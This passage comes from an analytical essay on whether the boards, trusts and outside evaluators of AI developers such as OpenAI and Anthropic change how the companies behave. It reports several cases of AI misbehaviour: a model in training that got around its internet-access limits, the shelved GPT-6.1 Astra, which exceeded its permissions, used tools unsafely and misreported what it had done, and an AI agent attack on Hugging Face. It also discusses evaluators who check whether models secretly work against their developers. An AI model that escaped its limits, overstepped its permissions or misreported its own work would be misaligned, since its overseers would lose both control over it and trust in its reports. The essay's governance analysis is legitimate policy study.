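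The attorneys general bargained successfully in 2025 because OpenAI could not safely complete the restructuring, or satisfy the investors behind the $6.6 billion, while two states might go to court to stop it. DeepMind's founders also had their best bargaining position before they signed. The attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks its terms, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, but they would now have to prove a breach.

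California's later investigation shows how hard that can be. Bonta's office opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI for information at the end of the month. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the office's November complaint, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

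The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. It accuses them of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the risky practices. No court has yet tested the allegations. California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no charitable mission. Those laws let the state argue about what OpenAI did to the public without having to prove what its directors considered when making decisions.

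California also has mixed interests. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about the jobs, tax revenue and economic growth that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first term keeps the company's headquarters there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California that year, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite these benefits, but a future attorney general might not if the state faced a deficit.

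On the fourth test, whether anyone can correct the guardians, OpenAI still does better than a Danish foundation, whose regulators leave bad management alone, or Anthropic's Trust, which only the company and its stockholders can take to court. State officials have shown that they can stop OpenAI's directors from giving away the nonprofit's control. The directors had to propose that change openly, and lawyers had a year to examine it. Whether officials can make the directors use that control is still unproven. The memorandum lets California charge the Foundation for experts to review a sale or a change in share rights, but it has no similar provision for experts to judge whether a model is safe to test.

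## Did the structures change what companies did? Decisions of 2024 to 2026

Guardians matter to the public only if they change how a company behaves, which is the second of the four tests. The evidence has to come from decisions in which serving the mission would have cost money. OpenAI and Anthropic have made several such decisions since 2024. They gave up the money in some cases but dropped a promise in others, and it is rarely clear that a board or a trust had much influence on the decision.

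### OpenAI's safety researchers and their computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and both resigned in May 2024. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

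That May, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was a share of what OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years (a hypothetical figure), the team's part would be 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI apparently found even that hard to spare, since a chip running safety experiments can't also train a new model or serve paying customers.

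OpenAI's managers decided who got the chips. The nonprofit's board still had complete legal control of the company and could have ordered them to keep the promise, but there is no public sign that it did. About two weeks after the resignations, the board set up a safety committee that included Altman, but OpenAI had already broken up the team by then. OpenAI has since disbanded its "mission alignment" team as well, according to a report in the newsletter Platformer cited in The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*.

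OpenAI also changed its position on advertising. In May 2024 Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort for OpenAI, but in January 2026 the company announced personalised ads. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) uses the reversal to argue that corporate ethics seldom withstand the pressure of quarterly earnings. But Altman had never ruled ads out, and OpenAI presented them as a way to give more people access. Advertising probably doesn't count as a safety issue under OpenAI's charter, so the directors could weigh the income against the mission, as any PBC board may.

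### Two pauses and a shelved model

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had better precautions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

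A pause sets a developer back against its rivals and leaves expensive computers with less to do, although some can be put to other work. The size of OpenAI's loss is not public. Any company whose software had just broken into another firm's systems would have had strong legal reasons to stop, and by September officials in California were investigating. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's structure made it more careful. The company also released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses, while rating it "critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI said the model could find new security flaws and devise attacks without human help with the right tools and access.

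The most visible sacrifice was OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model it had planned to release in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become less "lazy" when tasks got difficult. The company had to choose between that persistence and keeping the model within its limits.

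OpenAI gave up less by cancelling its flagship model than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month. OpenAI had added two more models to its range the week before and promised others soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Business customers would also have had little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so an ordinary board might well have shelved the model too.

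Jain explained the decision on the company's behalf. Neither Mint nor Israel National News mentions the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop a release. The committee may have asked for the delay privately, as its chair testified it had done with two earlier models. Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that the Foundation's board and the company's overlap heavily and intentionally. When nearly the same people sit on both boards, an outsider can hardly tell whether the Foundation or the company has acted.

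### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place before it trains or releases more capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version, in which Anthropic described its commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were late, keeping that commitment could have meant stopping work for months while rivals continued.

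In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish reports on the risks of its models and plans for improving its safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

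That argument is serious because, as in the earlier example of the risky launch, waiting achieves little if a rival would launch an equally dangerous system a month later. A pause by the leading developer also does more good than one by a follower, because it delays the most advanced models. But a company that is far ahead loses the least by pausing. The new policy leaves Anthropic free to carry on when a rival is close and the most money is at stake, and Anthropic itself judges the size of its lead.

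In the earlier policy, the company said it would consult the Trust on changes, so the trustees should have known about this one. Any advice they gave has not been made public. They could not have blocked the change through the board, because their appointees held at most three of its six seats that month. The Trust gained its board majority in April, but nothing public suggests that it has used that majority to restore the promise. Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy made decisions about releases, but they had to tell the board and the Trust first.

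### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic took a much more expensive risk when it refused to let the US military use its models to power fully autonomous weapons. It did not object to all military work, since its systems were reportedly used in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Mukunda's Bloomberg column *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, published in Bulgarian.

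In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies tied to adversary states. A California judge ruled in August that the administration's action was unlawful retaliation, but in September a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The dispute was therefore still unresolved when investors bought the company's shares in November.

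By refusing, Anthropic risked losing its government business and its sales to any contractor that feared upsetting the Pentagon. The damage to the rest of the company seems to have been limited. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 11,900 customers were paying it over $100,000 a year. Some of them may have liked the stand it took. But Amodei could not have foreseen this, and many chief executives would have given in to such a powerful customer.

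The Business Times suggests that control of the company lets Amodei say no to the Pentagon. But Anthropic gave the founders their 50.1 percent of the general vote only in the autumn, and the Trust's directors became a majority in April, after the designation. Neither arrangement was fully in place when Anthropic refused, and there is no public account of the trustees taking part. OpenAI, which also had guardians, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The two companies may not have faced the same demand, but their attitudes towards military work differed even though both had guardians.

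### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos, from general release because the model could find unknown security flaws, some of them decades old, in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave early access to 12 technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to 40 other organisations, so that they could prepare for the danger (Scorah and Petras 2026, *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*). Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone.

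Anthropic's management made the decision, and trustees reportedly encouraged it. If so, this is the closest thing to evidence that the Trust has influenced what happened to a particular product. The trustees cannot veto a launch, so they normally rely on encouragement and questions. To tell whether their encouragement changed the decision, we would need to know whether Amodei had wanted a wider release before he heard from them.

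He had several other reasons to be careful. Criminals with access to Mythos might have attacked the banks and cloud companies that buy AI models, and Anthropic could have faced lawsuits from them. Amazon and Google, which got early access, are also its investors and suppliers. The warning was good publicity too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research organization, said that Anthropic's post about the flaws left out many details that others would need to verify its claims.

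Other critics accepted that the danger was real but objected to how Anthropic chose its partners. Scorah and Petras called the decision to warn others laudable, but pointed out that Anthropic had invited no labour union, civil society group or AI accountability organisation. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) criticised Anthropic for deciding alone how to handle a threat it had created, without an independent evaluation or advance notice to a regulator. A few weeks later, it emerged that unauthorised users had got into Mythos anyway. On this view, the trustees cannot replace public authority, even if they gave good advice, because the public did not choose them or hear their advice.

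Anthropic's lobbying strengthens that complaint. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal law that the company had quietly circulated. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, showed that the danger was imminent and proved that nothing milder would work. An order would expire after 45 days. States would lose their own power to stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A weak federal power to halt training may be better than none, but the draft would leave decisions like the one about Mythos mostly with the developers. There is no sign of whether the Trust saw the draft.

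### What companies without guardians did

Restraint alone cannot show that guardians matter if ordinary companies hold back in similar ways. Meta has no guardians, and Mark Zuckerberg casts about 61 percent of its votes. In September 2026 he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). A month earlier, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). For years it had resisted shareholders who raised the issue, and it had just learned how much money neglecting a danger can cost.

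In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. No outside guardian took part in either decision, and the employees whose protests had led to the promise could not stop Google from removing it.

The table pairs some of these decisions. The last row comes from the July 2026 safety index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. Its evaluators accused all four companies of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, and gave no company a grade above C+ (WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026)).

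| Decision | Companies with guardians | Companies without |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a model over safety | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Meta, Muse (2026) |
| Restricting access to a new model at first | Anthropic, Mythos (2026) | Google, Gemini 4 Argon (2026) |
| Turning down some military work | Anthropic (2026) | Google (2018) |
| Weakening safety commitments | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta |

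The paired decisions are only roughly comparable. Meta delayed its model, while OpenAI dropped a planned release. Google limited access to Argon when it announced the model in September 2026, but not necessarily for the same reasons as Anthropic. The military cases differ most. Google gave up one contract to calm its own staff, whereas Anthropic held out after the government had begun to punish it. None of Meta's or Google's decisions looks as risky for the company as Anthropic's. Still, a reader who saw only the kinds of decision would struggle to tell which companies had guardians.

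### A study that compares structure with conduct

In a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. All three claim to be developing AI for humanity's benefit, but only Google, through its parent Alphabet, has an ordinary corporate structure. OpenAI has changed its structure twice, which also allows a comparison over time. If structure mattered much, the companies should have behaved differently when their missions became expensive.

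Lévesque concludes that the structures did not change what companies did. She writes that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favour of their financial interest. She attributes much of this to the cost of AI. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and companies making such losses need investors to keep funding them. In *Coming Soon* (2026), the announcement of her report, Lévesque says she expects stock market listings to further weaken the incentive to put the mission first, though they also give shareholder activists new openings.

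Most of the decisions above fit her conclusion. OpenAI denied its safety team the promised chips and started selling ads, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when keeping it threatened to hold the company back. But "all" and "any" are strong words, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is hard to describe as obedience to the market. Anthropic may have been protecting its reputation with customers and recruits, but if every sacrifice counts as a hidden investment, no conduct could prove the theory wrong. The refusal doesn't contradict her narrower claim that corporate structure alone does not force a company to live up to its mission, since nothing in Anthropic's structure is known to have forced Amodei to refuse.

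Her explanation also has a gap. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, so it depends far less on new investors than OpenAI or Anthropic does. If Google behaves the same way, the need to raise money cannot be the whole cause. Competition may explain more, and it affects companies regardless of who elects their boards. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, discuss Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. They explain that a company can recognise the danger of moving too fast and still decide not to slow down because its competitors won't.

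Three companies are also too few to reveal a modest effect. Suppose an ordinary developer puts the mission first in one in ten expensive decisions, and good guardians would raise that to two in ten. A company with guardians would still have about a one-in-three chance of never putting the mission first in five such decisions. An observer would then see no benefit, even though the guardians had doubled the rate. These figures are invented, but the real numbers of companies and known decisions are about that small.

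Other scholars think organisational form matters a great deal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) argues that a company's form shapes its capacity to serve the public, and that hybrids are incoherent because they combine for-profit incentives with nonprofit oversight. This position is closer to Lévesque's than it sounds, because she compares one ordinary corporation with companies that all sell equity to investors, whatever else their charters contain. Her cases don't show how a frontier developer with no investors would behave, because OpenAI gave up that form before its models were worth much.

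### Why credit is hard to assign

An act of restraint is stronger evidence that a company's guardians matter if it would have been unlikely without them. For example, an observer might start out 50 percent confident that the guardians matter. If a company with effective guardians would hold back a certain dangerous model nine times out of ten, and an ordinary company would do so eight times out of ten because it fears lawsuits, then seeing the model held back should raise the observer's confidence only to about 53 percent. Seeing a sacrifice that companies with effective guardians make half the time and ordinary companies make one time in twenty would raise it from 50 to about 91 percent.

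Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is close to the first case. Refusing the Pentagon looks more like the second, but only if Anthropic is compared with an ordinary company that has no guardians, and Anthropic would be unusual even without its Trust. Its seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since. The Straits Times reports that its leaders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. That pledge gives them less to lose personally from a cautious decision. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, said Anthropic would put safety ahead of profit when it had to choose, according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*. He thought this might put off some investors.

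The Danish research on foundation-owned companies ran into the same difficulty, because founders who already think long-term may be the ones who choose such a structure. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are also inconclusive. According to NDTV Profit, the company tells investors that its public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Anthropic may sincerely plan to do this, but companies also list such risks so that shareholders can't later complain they weren't warned.

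Pressure from staff is another possible cause. Wiblin argues that AI companies give way to criticism partly because they fear their employees will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. Google's retreat from military work in 2018 is an example of that pressure in a company with no guardians. Governments push in both directions. California's officials demanded more caution from OpenAI, while the Pentagon punished Anthropic for a refusal. Such pressures and a formal structure can also strengthen each other. An employee who objects to a launch may get a better hearing if the directors have a legal duty to consider the mission, and a trustee's advice may count for more if half the research staff agrees with it.

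We can tell whether a company's structure or its leaders' convictions determined a decision only when the two conflict, for instance if Anthropic's founders wanted to launch a model and the directors chosen by the trustees refused. OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive in November 2023, and the company took him back within days. No comparable disagreement at Anthropic has become public. The companies could provide evidence sooner by publishing their guardians' objections, what managers had planned to do, and what they did instead. Not For Private Gain says that much of the information needed to judge the OpenAI nonprofit's oversight is not public. The Trust's advice on Mythos is not public either.

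## Proposals to constrain boards from outside, 2020 to 2026

If OpenAI and Anthropic published their guardians' advice, outsiders could judge the guardians better, but the companies would still choose what to publish. Since 2020, researchers, employees and legislators have looked for checks on AI developers that would work no matter who elects the board. Most of these checks can expose a problem, but few can stop it.

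### Internal auditors and risk committees

Directors usually learn about risks from the managers they are supposed to supervise. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a remedy from ordinary corporate practice in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board rather than the chief executive.

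If a developer's policy requires a person to watch every overnight test of a new model, an internal auditor might pick 50 nights at random, compare the logs with the policy, and tell the directors how often nobody was watching. In 2023, when OpenAI's directors suspected Altman of misinforming them about safety reviews, an auditor could have looked up the reviews and reported back to them.

Internal auditors can see whatever records the board allows, but they can't halt a launch, and the company pays them. Schuett accepted that they would slow work down, that senior managers might capture them, and that they might not be good enough to spot bad practices. No leading developer seemed to have an internal audit team when he wrote, so he expected the first developer to create one would get most of the good publicity.

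Schuett left the practical details to others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers who should do the audits, what technical information they need and how often they should report. A company can protect its secrets better by using its own employees, but an outside firm is more independent. Audits that are too rare will produce outdated findings, while overly frequent ones will disrupt work.

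Schuett and others have also proposed a board risk committee, a small group of directors who would monitor risks closely and receive the auditors' reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such a committee, and Fan and Nguyen propose requiring one by law. A committee can stop only what the company's rules allow. OpenAI's can halt a release, but many such committees could only advise the other directors. Whoever elects the board also has a large say in who sits on the committee.

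### The windfall clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI developer to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. It resembles OpenAI's old profit cap, but it depends on the company's annual profit relative to world economic output, rather than on an investor's return.

The payments work like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit in its own band. The table uses illustrative rates and assumes a world output of $100 trillion and a company that earns $2 trillion in a year.

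| Band of annual profit | Share of world output | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | $200 billion |
| Above $10 trillion | Over 10% | 50% | Nothing |

The company would give away $209 billion, about a tenth of its profit. A company earning $90 billion would pay nothing, and only a handful of companies have ever earned more than that in a year. Signing in advance therefore has a low expected cost, and O'Keefe and colleagues thought directors could justify it to shareholders by pointing to the goodwill it would bring.

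A windfall clause would be much harder to enforce. A company that owed $200 billion could hire excellent lawyers, and might move its profits to an affiliate that had never signed or spend so much on computing that it reported little profit. Someone would need the right to inspect its accounts and sue. No leading developer is known to have signed such a clause. Like the profit cap, it would not delay a dangerous launch.

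### Employees who warn the public

Employees often know about a danger before auditors do. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that departing OpenAI staff had been pressed to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for protection for staff who go public after other channels have failed.

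Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but an AI developer can take large risks without breaking any law. California partly closed this gap with SB 53, signed in September 2025. The law bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't cover most other staff or protect someone who goes to a journalist. An employee who speaks up has no power to stop anything and may find it hard to get another job in a small industry.

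In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, but if their colleagues are now afraid to talk, outside evaluators will learn less.

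### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that every leading developer give outside experts continuing access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would too.

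Amodei admitted that his company's own reports could not serve this purpose. They run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote, as quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Evaluators were also the first step of a larger plan in which companies, and later governments, would agree to limit the pace of AI development. A company is more likely to slow down if it can confirm that its rivals have too.

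The companies then had to decide what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports.

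Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the need is great enough.

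Other evaluators get less. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Middle | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions |
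| Highest (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Findings without approval, subject to redactions |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These are strong terms for a voluntary arrangement, but METR can only publish its findings. It has no right to delay a model's release, and no law requires Anthropic to keep inviting it back.

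### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, mostly with staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
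| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee with a serious complaint about managers would therefore hesitate to approach Apollo.

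Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that the assessors were like employees who could discuss company matters only with approved colleagues, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

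Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but found that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Judging by the published terms, he is right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. The assessors could still learn a good deal about particular models. METR will set its own priorities within the training run, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer study with broader access in early 2027.

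### Which rules are binding

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to four things:

- controls to monitor its models and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them
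- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems

The signatories of the White House AI accord accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For now, each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor. Trump called the approach "self-policing", as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

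Schuett's design has in effect become the official American standard, but there is no one to enforce it. The Accord also covers Google and Meta, which have no guardians. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect the whole board, so he can decide who is available to serve on the independent committee.

Some states have gone further. Illinois will require annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026.

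| Measure | Who checks the company | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit and board risk committee | Staff and directors | No, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Windfall clause | Whoever can sue under the contract | Only on companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | Employees and state officials | Yes |
| Illinois audits | Independent auditors | Yes, from 2028 |
| California's 2026 laws on auditors | Auditors and state officials | Yes |
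| White House Accord | Auditors chosen by the company | No |
| Embedded evaluators | METR and others | Only under agreements the companies chose to make |

The gap before 2028 matters because Amodei argued for evaluators on the grounds that AI was improving faster than legislatures could act. Until then, much of the constraint on developers will have to come from their own promises.

### Holding a company to its stated mission

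The third part of Lévesque's AI Now study covers ways to enforce the missions that she thinks the companies' structures have failed to protect. She suggests that civil society groups use shareholder activism and securities law, which imposes more requirements on a company once it lists its shares.

A listed company must not mislead investors about anything important. If a company said it tested every model before release, and its shares fell when investors learned it had not, they could sue for their losses. But a court is unlikely to treat a phrase like "benefit humanity" as a factual claim that an investor relied on. Precise safety promises are more useful in court, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Any damages would go to investors rather than to people the model had harmed.

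Activist shareholders can question directors in public and propose resolutions, but they will lose if the founders hold a majority of the votes. Those with enough shares in a public benefit corporation can also sue its directors, but Delaware's lenient standard makes such suits hard to win. These actions would rarely stop a launch, although they could make it harder for a company to say one thing and do another. State attorneys general have stronger powers over OpenAI because a charity controls it.

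### Will auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to report favorably. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

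Some of the arrangements at AI companies look uncomfortably like the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. Zvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

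METR avoids the payment problem by taking no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations and public money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But it still depends on the companies for access, and a company that disliked its reports could invite another evaluator instead. The experiment in Gujarat suggests a better design, in which developers pay into a common fund and a public body assigns the evaluators and rechecks some of their work. The companies would resist losing the choice of evaluator, and they would have a fair concern about secrets, because the evaluator assigned to them this year might be assigned to a rival the next.

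### Do outsiders know enough?

After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI. They had six days on site in total and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that good methods for overseeing groups of AI agents didn't yet exist, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

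Longer access helps, but there are still very few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He added that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

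Evaluators can be useful without answering hard scientific questions, such as whether a model would secretly resist its developers, which the developers can't answer with confidence either. With access to the logs, evaluators can easily check simpler facts, such as whether somebody watched the overnight test. Many of the complaints about OpenAI, from the safety reviews of 2023 to the tests it resumed before the Hugging Face attack, concern facts of this kind. An evaluator that can see the records and say publicly what it was unable to check could settle many of them, so it matters a great deal that OpenAI's assessors have no such task.

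It is hard to find auditors who are both expert and independent. People who can judge a frontier model have often worked at one of the few companies that build them, or may want to. An auditor with no ties to the industry would be easier to trust, but a company could mislead them more easily.

### Which checks still need a special board

A government agency that could block dangerous models would do the most to make special corporate structures unnecessary. Amodei called for one earlier in 2026. Under his proposal, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would have to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. In the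 earlier example of the risky launch, even a board loyal only to its shareholders would have to wait, and so would the company's rivals.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes other ways to make rivals wait. In one version, developers agree to have a single auditor test their models, and all of them pause if any model fails. In another, the law requires the tests and the pause. An agreement between companies could come sooner than a law, but a developer that expected to win the race would have little reason to join. Amodei has warned that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without the government's help.

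In November Amodei (2026) added *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. His company would have to obey such a law whatever its trustees thought, and so would Meta. But an agency could miss what happens inside a company before anyone submits a model for testing. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so the board would remain responsible for some of the oversight.

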